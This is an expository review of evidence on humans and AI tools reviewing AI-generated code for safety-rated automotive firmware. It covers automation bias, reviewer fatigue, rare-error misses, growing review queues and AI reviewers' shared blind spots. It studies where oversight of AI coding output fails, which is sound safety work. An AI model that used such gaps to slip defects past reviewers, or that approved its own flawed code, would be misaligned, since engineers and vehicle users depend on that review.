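When people can choose between an AI's work and a person's, some move away from the AI's. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals for *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*. They analyzed data from 93 people, including all the professionals, after excluding anyone who had withheld consent or failed most of the attention checks.

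Each participant saw four real security flaws in Java programs, with two patches for each flaw. GPT-4o had written one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, but participants didn't know this. After they picked the better patch, the questionnaire falsely attributed one patch to a human and the other to a language model, and let them change their choice.

| Attribution of the patch they had picked | All participants | Students | Professionals |
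|---|---|---|---|
| To a language model | 17.2% switched (32 of 186) | 19.0% (30 of 158) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |
| To a human | 6.5% switched (12 of 186) | 6.3% (10 of 158) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |

Some people switch whenever they get a second chance, so the 6.5% is a baseline. Attribution to a language model raised the switching rate by about 11 percentage points, and the students accounted for all of the increase. The professionals appear indifferent to the attribution, but they made only 28 choices under each one. Two switches in 28 are compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 23%, so the experiment is too small to show whether professionals share the students' preference.

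This is evidence of bias against AI, but it doesn't rule out automation bias. Both patches passed the tests, and the researchers had checked that both fixed the flaw, so participants had no error to catch. Someone can prefer human work and still overlook a mistake in the AI's. Code reviewers also rarely have a human-written alternative. They usually have to approve the change or send it back, and sending it back takes time. Even in this study, participants kept the patch attributed to a language model 83% of the time.

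The participants' written reasons did not reliably explain their behaviour. In 25 of the 44 switches, the reasons did not mention who had supposedly made the patches. Some of these participants may have looked again and changed their minds, while others may have been influenced by the attribution without saying so or without noticing.

*An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between behaviour and self-report with labels unrelated to AI. In the study, 37 students reviewed Java patches labelled as high or low priority. They spent a different amount of time on high-priority patches and rated them as better, although the researchers had controlled for quality. The label did not change whether they accepted a patch, and they did not report any influence from it.

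### When the AI writes the review

The best evidence that reviewers follow an AI's lead comes from an experiment in which the AI reviewed code it had not written. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024) analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed small Java and Python programs containing planted issues. They started a third of the reviews from scratch and another third from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit. For the rest, they received a list of every planted issue, presented to them as an automated review.

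| | Started from scratch | Started from GPT-4's review |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported per review, mean | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% |
| Different lines with comments, across all reviews | 484 | 371 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues but did not find more of those planted in the code. The additional issues GPT-4 raised were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their severity at an average of 1.6 out of 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. GPT-4 also missed some serious errors, including a program's use of base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. Its reviews did not save the developers time or make them more confident.

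The developers found 50% of the planted issues, only slightly more than the 42% that GPT-4's reviews had already named on average. If they had kept those and found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached about 71%. The issues that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, which would explain part of the shortfall. But the developers' comments clustered on the lines that GPT-4 had pointed out, which suggests that they also searched less where the AI had found nothing, as in an error of omission.

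*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), a study of AI review agents, cites the experiment as a caution against trusting AI-written reviews too much. The warning is fair, but the experiment can't show that the trust was specific to AI, because none of the developers received the same list under a colleague's name. A human's list might have drawn their attention in the same way, which would be anchoring rather than automation bias.

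Tufano and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue, but the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly halving the odds to doubling them. Most of the planted issues concerned structure or documentation, and only 22% in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs were functional defects. A newer model would probably identify more of the planted issues, so the final reviews would improve even if the developers still added little.

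Developers who received the complete list usually reported everything on it. Every item was correct, so this can't count as automation bias. To study errors of commission, researchers would have to put false claims on the list and count how many the developers kept. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing an AI's review only after the human reviewer has submitted comments, which at least keeps the AI from influencing the first search.

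### Students who knew the code might be wrong

In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Riegel and colleagues (2026) studied 917 students in an introductory C course at the University of Auckland. The students were warned that the model they would use, GPT-4o-mini, was likely to make mistakes, and were told to read its code carefully. They wrote prompts for the model, and a platform ran the resulting code against hidden tests. If the code passed, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small planted bug, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one.

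The students handled the planted bugs well. When the first code they received contained one, 67.6% responded by editing it themselves, and 92.2% of these edits produced working code without another prompt. The students did worse when the model's own code failed, often because it did not match the task. Then only 45.4% edited the code first, and 63.3% of the edits succeeded. The typical repair was also larger, at 24 changed characters compared with 4 for planted bugs. Pădurean and colleagues caution against treating this as a pure comparison of difficulty, because the platform planted bugs only in code that was otherwise correct.

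The students already knew from a failed test that the code was wrong, so the study measures how well novices repair code and can't show whether a warning helps people find errors on their own. It suggests that a small coding mistake is easy to fix once someone knows it exists. A reviewer of the torque function has no failed test to start from, and the scaling error comes from misunderstanding what the code must do, which is closer to the kind of failure the students found harder.

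### Deference, distrust or both

The older evidence that programmers defer to AI assistants comes from an experiment that Perry and colleagues published in 2023. Participants who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The assistant used a version of Codex, a model now several generations old, and the participants were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's. The experiment is useful mainly as an early warning that programmers can be more confident in worse code.

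*SWE-chat* (2026) provides newer data from developers using coding agents in their own work. When the agent had written practically all of a change, a scanning tool found security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate for changes written by people alone and 3.2 times the rate for changes written by people and agents together. Developers may be failing to check what the agent writes, or agents may make more such mistakes in the first place, but a count of weaknesses in finished code can't distinguish between these explanations.

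In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey about AI-assisted development, only 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% said they had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. The second figure is hard to interpret without a comparison, since most experienced programmers have probably approved a colleague's code that later turned out to contain a bug. Respondents who accepted code because it "looks right" also reported subtle bugs more often. This finding is more informative, although it is only a correlation between two self-reports.

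Records of actual reviews are ambiguous too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detected AI use, and the rate for those with AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may come from a few very active accounts and does not look like a general habit of letting AI-generated code through.

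There is also good evidence of distrust. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers steered and edited an agent's work step by step because they considered code generated in one go unreliable. Most of AUMOVIO's developers and most practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues also had reservations about AI-generated code.

Both accounts could be true if reviewers say they distrust AI and then defer to it. Some findings suggest this happens. Rahman and colleagues' respondents trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones but reported largely the same range of checks for both. Khojah and colleagues' participants said they read labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved over it in the same way.

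However, "deference" is too strong a word for this. A reviewer who treats AI-generated code like a colleague's code is treating both equally and would pass the attribution test. The evidence fits better with sincere distrust that changes little about how people review. That can still be a safety problem. If a model makes different mistakes from a colleague, for instance by choosing a real but wrong signal name, even an unbiased reviewer may miss them in the usual review.

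A more specific danger is that reviewers of AI-generated code shift their attention from logic to style, and so look in the wrong place while believing that they are being careful. The evidence so far comes from interviews with 12 people, some of whom reported this shift. It seems plausible, and a firm could check for it cheaply by comparing the comments its reviewers leave on AI-generated and human-written changes.

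The evidence for deference also comes mostly from people working with code they had asked an AI to write, while the evidence for distrust comes largely from people judging code someone else submitted. This difference matters if a firm counts the developer who prompted the assistant as the human reviewer, because that developer has already seen the tool's explanation and wants to finish the task. An independent colleague is probably less exposed to automation bias, unless the code comes with an AI-written review.

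### What better tools may do to reviewers

The AI models in these experiments made mistakes often enough to keep people wary. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but older research on automation suggests that this could make the remaining ones harder to catch. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh found that people missed more failures of an automated monitor when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

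A better assistant can make the product safer even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose an old assistant puts serious errors in 10 of every 100 functions and reviewers catch 60% of them, so 4 remain. A new assistant puts errors in only 2, but reviewers have relaxed and catch just 30%, so 1.4 remain. A firm that still assumed a 60% catch rate would expect only 0.8. If the firm had used that rate to justify rating the assistant TD1, the ISO 26262 class for high confidence in detecting a tool's errors, its safety case would be weaker than it appears.

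None of the experiments described here used embedded C or code with an ASIL rating. The Auckland students wrote C, but their tasks were small exercises with arrays, matrices and binary numbers. Embedded reviewers might be less prone to automation bias because formal inspections give them set roles and lists of errors to look for. But they might be more prone to it because checking a claim often means finding a page in a datasheet or asking another supplier, while accepting the AI's comment takes no effort. No good evidence yet shows which effect is larger.

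*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists automation bias among the questions about AI-written pull requests that need controlled and field studies. For embedded software, such a study would need firmware engineers to review functions with errors that the supplied checks do not reveal. The researchers would attribute each function at random to an AI or to a named colleague and count the errors the engineers catch. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) uses agent-written Python with defects that the supplied checks miss. Participants can find them only by inspecting the code, thinking about the requirements or running further tests.

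## Review fatigue and the volume of generated code

Even a reviewer who judges AI-generated code independently needs enough time and attention to find its errors. When a reviewer misses an error they should have caught, people often blame review fatigue, a term they use for four different problems with different remedies. For example, a break helps a reviewer whose attention has faded, but not one who has forgotten how interrupts work.

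| Problem | What happens | Where missed errors should cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Decline over a session | Attention fades the longer someone reads | Late in long reviews, with recovery after a break |
| Overload | The queue exceeds the available hours, so the reviewer reads faster | In busy weeks, in any part of a change |
| Habituation | After many sound changes, the reviewer expects another one | After a long run without a serious error, even on a quiet day |
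| Loss of understanding | The reviewer no longer writes such code | In errors that take specialist knowledge to see, increasingly over the years |

Habituation and loss of understanding are not fatigue in the everyday sense, because they can affect a well-rested reviewer with an empty queue. The patterns also overlap, since busy weeks tend to include long review sessions. A firm can still partly separate them by recording how long each review took, how many other reviews were waiting, and when the reviewer last found a serious error.

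### Attention over a session

The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied fading attention in the 1940s because British radar operators were missing signals. Observers watched a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and reported each double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the later ones. Psychologists call this kind of sustained watching "vigilance".

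The closest experiment in code review, *First Come First Served* (2022), varied the position of a bug within a change. In it, 106 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change with two planted bugs, one in the first file and one in the last. One bug was a boundary error, which could also occur in an engine check, that denied a discount to customers at the lowest qualifying level. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The difference for the other bug was smaller, 52% against 43%, and could be due to chance. Most participants thought the position had made no difference to them.

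Fading attention would explain the result, but so would a reviewer who finds one bug and then stops looking.

*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for an effect of file order in 330,343 pull requests from 182 GitHub projects. Of the files listed first, 56.7% later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. The difference is small, and a file can need a fix for reasons unrelated to the review. The size of the change had a clearer effect on attention. Each additional file reduced a given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. If that rate holds throughout, going from 5 files to 15 cuts the odds by about 60%.

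GitHub lists files alphabetically by default, so in a firmware project `adc_config.h` would appear near the top and `timer_isr.c`, which might contain the riskiest interrupt routine, would appear near the bottom.

### Why people miss rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first showed this in a laboratory search task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

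Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal screening.

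The two settings differed in more than the rarity of cancer. In the second, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, so it can't easily explain the lower miss rate.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings did not reliably change. In a leading model, people also have a threshold for giving up the search. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the combined estimate may be too high.

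Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, and after a quarter of the searches asked whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. If they are right, habituation and fading attention are less separate than they seem, because long runs without a target are boring.

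### Does this apply to reading code?

Mackworth's findings apply poorly to code review because the signals in vigilance experiments disappear, while code stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same point about radiology, where an image stays in view until the expert moves on. The mammogram study is therefore the better comparison.

But a radiologist knows roughly what a cancer looks like, while nothing in the electric vehicle's torque function looks like a scaling error. To find one, the reviewer has to suspect the constant and check it against the battery maker's specification. The rarity of errors could still affect when the reviewer stops looking. A reviewer who has checked the specification for 50 changes and found every constant correct has some reason not to check it for the next one.

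Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Code reviewers rarely get feedback this quickly, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect for them. But radiologists don't find out immediately when they miss a cancer either, and the clinic's miss rate was still high.

Serious functional errors can be rare even when reviewers often find minor problems, such as an unclear name. Finding minor problems keeps review from feeling like a fruitless search, but it may also keep reviewers from noticing how rare serious errors are.

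The most direct evidence on programmers comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed them despite containing a defect in two. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of the 71 attempts that produced a usable result. In 34 of the 43 attempts where they failed to fix it, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for their confidence that the code met the requirements. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on attempts where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

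A recent failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This fits habituation, though 11 tasks from six people are weak evidence. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. They did better in the second half of the session (51%) than in the first (28%), after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, so tiredness was evidently not the main problem.

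Two-thirds of the tasks in that experiment contained a defect, far more than a firm would tolerate. A direct test of how the rarity of defects affects review would give every reviewer 20 changes, including the same faulty function. For some reviewers, ten of the changes would contain serious errors, while for others only the faulty function would.

Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected if both have grown used to seeing correct code. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that combining several people's image labels usually reduced misses, but not when targets appeared in only 10% of the images, because in one version of the task individuals were already missing more than half of them. Code review has an advantage here because one objection can stop a change without a majority. Even so, two habituated reviewers will miss the same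 error more often than their separate miss rates suggest.

### Better generators and rarer errors

As coding models improve, serious errors in their output become rarer, and reviewers may catch a smaller share of them, partly because rare errors are easier to miss. Models that compile and test their own code also remove the easy errors first, so those left for the reviewer are harder to find on average.

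Better models can still reduce the number of errors that get past review, even if reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer. In the mammogram study, the miss rate rose 2.5 times while cancers became 50 times rarer, so missed cancers fell from 6 per 100 cases when half the cases had cancer to 0.3 per 100 when 1% did. The miss rate also cannot exceed 100%. If reviewers now miss 40% of serious errors, a model that makes less than 40% as many would leave fewer errors in the same amount of code even if the reviewers caught none.

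However, the amount of code may increase. In the earlier comparison of two assistants, 4 serious errors per 100 functions remained after review with the old assistant and 1.4 with the new one. If the firm uses the new assistant to produce 1,000 functions instead of 100, the product will contain 14 serious errors instead of 4, despite the lower error rate.

### How fast people can read code

The evidence on reading speed is old, and much of it comes from people with a stake in reviews. Fagan, who invented the inspection method, reported on its success at IBM in a 1976 paper. He planned for about 125 lines an hour in private preparation and 150 in the meeting. He limited teams to two sessions a day of up to two hours each, because they found fewer errors after that. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) recounts that inspection found 82% of all known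 defects in the IBM system. Inspection found 38 defects per thousand lines, compared with 8 for unit tests.

The best-known figures come from a 2006 study of about 2,500 code reviews by 50 developers at Cisco. SmartBear, which sells code review software, conducted the study on a team that used its product. It recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, for no longer than 60 to 90 minutes. In 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, reviewers found fewer defects per line than average. The study counted the defects that reviewers found, but the number they missed was unknown. Reviewers may have found few defects in some of the fast reviews because the code was simple or good.

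Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk published a more independent analysis in 2009, using data from a training course in which programmers reviewed their own exercises. Programmers who reviewed 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. Someone reviewing another person's code, or a model's, would probably need longer, because they would first have to work out what it does.

At 200 lines an hour, a 400-line change takes two hours and a 4,000-line change takes twenty. Suppose that a developer used to produce 400 lines a week and now produces 4,000 with an agent:

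| | 400 lines | 4,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer at 200 lines an hour | 2 hours | 20 hours |
| Working days, at no more than four hours of review a day | Half a day | 5 days |
| Fagan's team of four, preparation and meeting | About 23 person-hours | About 235 person-hours |
| Time per line if the reviewer still has only two hours | 18 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

Under Fagan's limit of four hours a day, reviewing each such developer's code would take all of one reviewer's permitted hours for the week. A formal inspection would take about six person-weeks. If the firm keeps the reviewer's time at two hours, the reviewer has less than two seconds per line, enough to notice odd formatting but not to consult a datasheet.

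### What AI has done to the queue

Measured increases are so far much smaller than tenfold, at least in ordinary software. The most detailed figures are in Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). Faros sells tools for measuring developers' work. It used records from 22,000 developers, and for each team compared the two quarters when AI use was lowest with the two when it was highest:

| Measure | Change |
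|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Files edited per pull request | +59.7% |
| Pull requests a developer deals with per day | +67.4% |
| Median time in review | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |

If the first two averages can be multiplied, each developer merges about 76% more changed lines. A review that took two hours at 200 lines an hour would then take about three and a half hours. Time in review rose much more than that, perhaps because reviewers were already busy. When reviewers are close to capacity, a modest increase in changes to review can make the wait much longer.

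The 31.3% is a relative increase, so if 10% of changes had previously gone in unreviewed, about 13% would do so now. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) notes that the figure depends on what GitHub and similar platforms record. Some developers now review a change inside their conversation with the agent, which leaves no comments on the pull request, so the change would look unreviewed. Faros also compared earlier and later periods, so other developments at those companies may have contributed to the increase.

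Treude and Baltes cite GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, whereas Faros found that agents opened fewer than 1% of pull requests at its customers. Findings about agents on GitHub may therefore not apply to a company's own developers.

Studies disagree about whether AI makes code changes larger. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that many researchers used the same public dataset but reached opposite conclusions about change size, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and projects they selected. It also reports that most agent-written pull requests receive no review, and that code quality does not explain why people merge some of them without comment.

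When people review AI-generated code, they don't seem to rush it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests drew slightly more comments and merged slightly faster than human ones, but both differences were negligible. OpenAI's Codex was an exception in 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that its pull requests closed about ten times faster than human ones, but did not establish whether anyone had examined them properly.

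Reviewers also spend time on code that nobody ends up using. The *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) from LinearB, another vendor of developer analytics, draws on 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, by Lines, reports that AI-assisted pull requests merged at less than half the rate of human-written ones. If reviewers also read the rejected changes, each accepted AI-assisted change requires at least twice as many reviews as an accepted human-written one.

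Firms may be deliberately adding to the pressure on reviewers. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A reviewer there who sends a change back also slows the company's progress toward that goal.

It is harder to show that a heavy load makes reviewers miss more defects. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. Reviewers who had done more reviews were less likely to catch the defect. Overload could explain this, but the study counted all of a developer's reviews, not how many were waiting at the time, and reviewers with the highest counts may also have received the hardest changes.

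None of these figures are for safety-rated firmware. In *Tool integration provides AI with the guardrails needed for embedded code generation*, Camacho and Krilenko (2026) think that volume is the main problem for such firmware too, and that developers can't keep up through traditional review alone. Both work for Parasoft, which sells the testing tools they recommend, and they give no measurements of review queues.

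### Reviewers who no longer write the code

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony that automation leaves people to step in when it fails but takes away the practice they need to do so. A firmware engineer may know about torn reads because they once spent two days tracking one down. If a model writes all the interrupt code, fewer engineers will have that experience, and reviewers could miss such errors however much time they have.

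In *Looks Fine to Me*, more skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six people counted as beginners and seven as advanced. Frequent users of AI agents did neither better nor worse than others. One regular AI user interviewed for the same work described their coding skills as "getting rusty", but the experiment didn't follow anyone over time, so it can't show that using agents erodes skill.

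Vendors' surveys support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. TestMu AI (formerly LambdaTest), which sells software testing services, reports its main result in the title of *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). Without a matching figure for code written by colleagues, the 81% doesn't establish that understanding has declined. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports on a survey for Undo, a debugging company, which found that AI had moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it.

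Loss of understanding would be the hardest of the four problems to notice, because queues and review times can stay normal while reviewers gradually stop asking about interrupts. The errors they miss may take years to appear in vehicles.

### Can a firm hold the load steady?

People who think review can cope with AI-generated code usually propose smaller changes, better tools and closer attention to the riskiest code. These measures suit ordinary software but help less in ASIL-rated work, because ISO 26262 requires verification of every software unit and carmakers' teams generally review every change.

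Splitting a 4,000-line change into ten changes of 400 lines makes each session shorter, which should help with fading attention, but the total review time is still twenty hours. Splitting can also separate lines that a reviewer needs to see together, such as the interrupt routine that stores the torque limit and the function that reads it. In *Does Order Matter?*, pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bug fixes, and both very small and very large ones had higher rates. The study can't show that size caused the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that smaller changes are always safer.

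Better tools can remove some of the reviewer's work. Camacho and Krilenko suggest that tests written from the requirements would free reviewers to concentrate on matters such as architecture and resource use, but they still expect reviewers to confirm that the code is correct, which requires reading it. A tool that removes most of the visible errors may also strengthen habituation, because reviewers see even fewer errors.

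Selecting changes for review by risk would save the most time if reviewers could skip the rest. Treude and Baltes found the idea in 14 of the 50 industry documents they examined, but none of the measurements in those documents tested whether it improved review. In ASIL work, a team can use risk to decide how deeply to review a change, and it can review QM code more lightly if it has shown that this code can't interfere with safety functions. A low risk score can't justify leaving an ASIL D function unchecked. Automatic scores can also mislead, since a one-line edit that changes a constant in the torque function from 50 to 100 doubles the permitted torque.

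A better answer is to use some of the time AI saves for review. Suppose five developers each generate 2,000 lines a week, five times as much as before, and review 2,000 lines of a colleague's. At 200 lines an hour, each person reviews for ten hours a week, or two hours a day, which is within Fagan's limit. On these figures, AI could raise output considerably without anyone reading faster. The plan fails if managers expect developers to use the saved time to produce more code, or if only one of the five understands the motor controller well enough to review it.

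For safety-rated code, the firm has to limit the code it accepts to what its qualified reviewers have time to check. At 200 lines an hour, a team with 20 qualified review hours a week can accept 4,000 lines a week, even if its agents could produce more. This limit addresses overload and long sessions but not habituation, since the reviewer may still go months without seeing a serious error. If reviewing replaces most of the team's programming, it could also speed up the loss of understanding.

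## Whether other checks can take over from the human reviewer

A firm whose reviewers cannot keep up with its coding agents may want other checks to do some of the reviewing. The main candidates are AI reviewers, AI-written tests, static analysis and formal proof. Any of them can replace a human reviewer for the errors it reliably catches. If the firm also keeps human reviewers, the combination works best when the human and the other checks miss different errors, which is the last of the five premises behind relying on human review.

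### What it means for checks to be independent

Two checks are independent if one missing an error does not change the probability that the other misses it. The share of errors that get past both is then the product of their miss rates, as in the first case of the layered-checks example. At the other extreme, a reviewer who misses every error the tests miss does not reduce the number that get through.

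ISO 26262 applies this idea to failures in a product. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*, a glossary of the standard's terms, defines dependent failures as those whose probability of occurring together is not the product of their separate probabilities. According to Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, "independence" in the standard can also mean organizational separation. A reviewer in another department is independent in that sense but may overlook the same errors as the developer.

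Checks can differ in who does them, which tools they use or what information they draw on. Using different people protects against one person's haste or wish to finish. Using different tools, such as two language models, protects against a weakness that only one of them has. Using different information means comparing the code with different sources, such as the requirement and the sensor's datasheet.

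Whether reviewers find the scaling error in the electric vehicle's torque function depends mostly on what information they have. One person with the battery maker's specification can find it, while two people and two models may all accept the wrong step size if they see only the code.

Even people who work separately make some of the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students independently write 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

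The alternatives to a human reviewer differ mainly in what they compare the code with:

| Check | Compares the code with | Typically misses | May share the blind spots of |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer | The rest of the project and general knowledge | Errors that depend on hardware or product knowledge | The model that wrote the code, and a human who trusts the same comment |
| AI-written tests | The model's idea of the right result | A misread requirement | The model that wrote the code |
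| Sound static analysis | A fixed list of error types | Wrong behaviour that breaks no rule | The engineer who configured it |
| Formal proof | A written specification | Whatever the specification omits or gets wrong | Whoever wrote the specification |

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

The broadest test of AI reviewers is CRBugBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft presented in October 2026 in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They collected real bugs that people had found and fixed, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. They gave an AI reviewer that change and the surrounding project without saying it contained a bug, and the reviewer listed the problems it saw in order of severity. Three language models then voted on whether the list included the known bug.

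The benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at a large company. On the open-source tasks, the top five comments from the best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs. Those from Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the change was merged, and Opus 5 found 79.6% of these. People discovered the other half only later, and Opus 5 found 64.2% of those. If human and AI reviewers missed errors independently, the two figures should be about the same. The gap suggests that the bugs people miss are somewhat harder for the AI too, although the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. An AI reviewer that finds nearly two-thirds of the bugs people missed would still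 be a valuable addition.

The paper estimates that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%. This figure adds the 50% that people caught to 64.2% of the remaining half. It assumes that reviewers given the AI's list would still catch everything they caught without it. There is some reason to doubt this, because reviewers' comments in Tufano and colleagues' experiment clustered in the places the AI had flagged.

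Results fell by up to 25.5% on the private code. Only 22.8% of its bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Much of the rest may come from a lack of knowledge that exists only inside the company. Firmware that depends on a supplier's datasheet may have the same problem.

AI reviewers that failed to diagnose a bug had usually opened the file containing it. Six leading models opened the right file in 95.6% of runs but diagnosed the bug correctly in only 56.2%. In one task, all the models approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the description of the change both described the code's intended behavior. The torque function's comment about "one consistent copy" could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way. The models ran code in only about 8% of their steps, so they worked mostly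 by reading, as human reviewers do.

CRBugBench covers Python, Rust, C#, Java and JavaScript/TypeScript, but not C or C++. Its scores therefore don't show how often an AI reviewer would notice a torn read, a wrong register bit or an overflowing stack.

### Newer results for C and C++

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes that had introduced security flaws into nine projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including the Firefox browser and the encryption library OpenSSL. A model received credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws, with GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 close behind, while the weakest model found 32.5%.

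C code is therefore no barrier to the best models, at least when they look for security flaws. The type of error matters more than the language. On average, the models found 73.1% of memory-safety flaws, such as writing past the end of an array, but only 51.5% of logic errors, which are closer to a wrong limit or scale. Ten of the flaws involved timing between parallel tasks, and no model found more than six of them in an ordinary review. A more elaborate review program from Anthropic found all ten, but its typical review cost about ten times as much.

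Yang and colleagues' results also provide a direct test of whether the models miss flaws independently. All eight models missed the same 23 flaws, whereas multiplying their separate miss rates predicts that fewer than one would get past all of them. Some flaws may simply be hard, the models may share training data, or the AI judge may have been too strict on those cases, and the study can't separate these explanations. In any case, a firm that multiplied the miss rates would greatly underestimate how many flaws all the models miss.

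A firm also couldn't use such a reviewer to approve changes automatically when it has no comments. Opus 5.5 still reported at least one problem in 85.3% of the changes after the known flaw had been repaired. Some of those problems may be real, and someone would have to decide which.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha et al., 2026) reports much lower figures for older models. Systems based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini found about a third of the known defects in Python projects. The commercial reviewer Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem useful could therefore greatly overestimate how many defects it finds.

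Pereira and colleagues excluded bugs that their filtering model could not infer from the code alone. This is reasonable for comparing AI reviewers fairly, but it leaves out errors like the one in the torque function's scale, which a reviewer can find only by checking another document.

### When one AI reviews another's code

When an AI product reviews AI-written code, it is often the same product that wrote the code. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 248,641 AI-written changes that an AI had also reviewed. The product that wrote the change reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product did so in 45,269. Some changes received both kinds of review, and people may also have reviewed them.

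A model may review its own work poorly. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from another source. The average rate of this blind spot was 64.5%. The models tested are now old, but the result is a reason to start the review in a new session, so that the reviewing model doesn't treat the code as its own.

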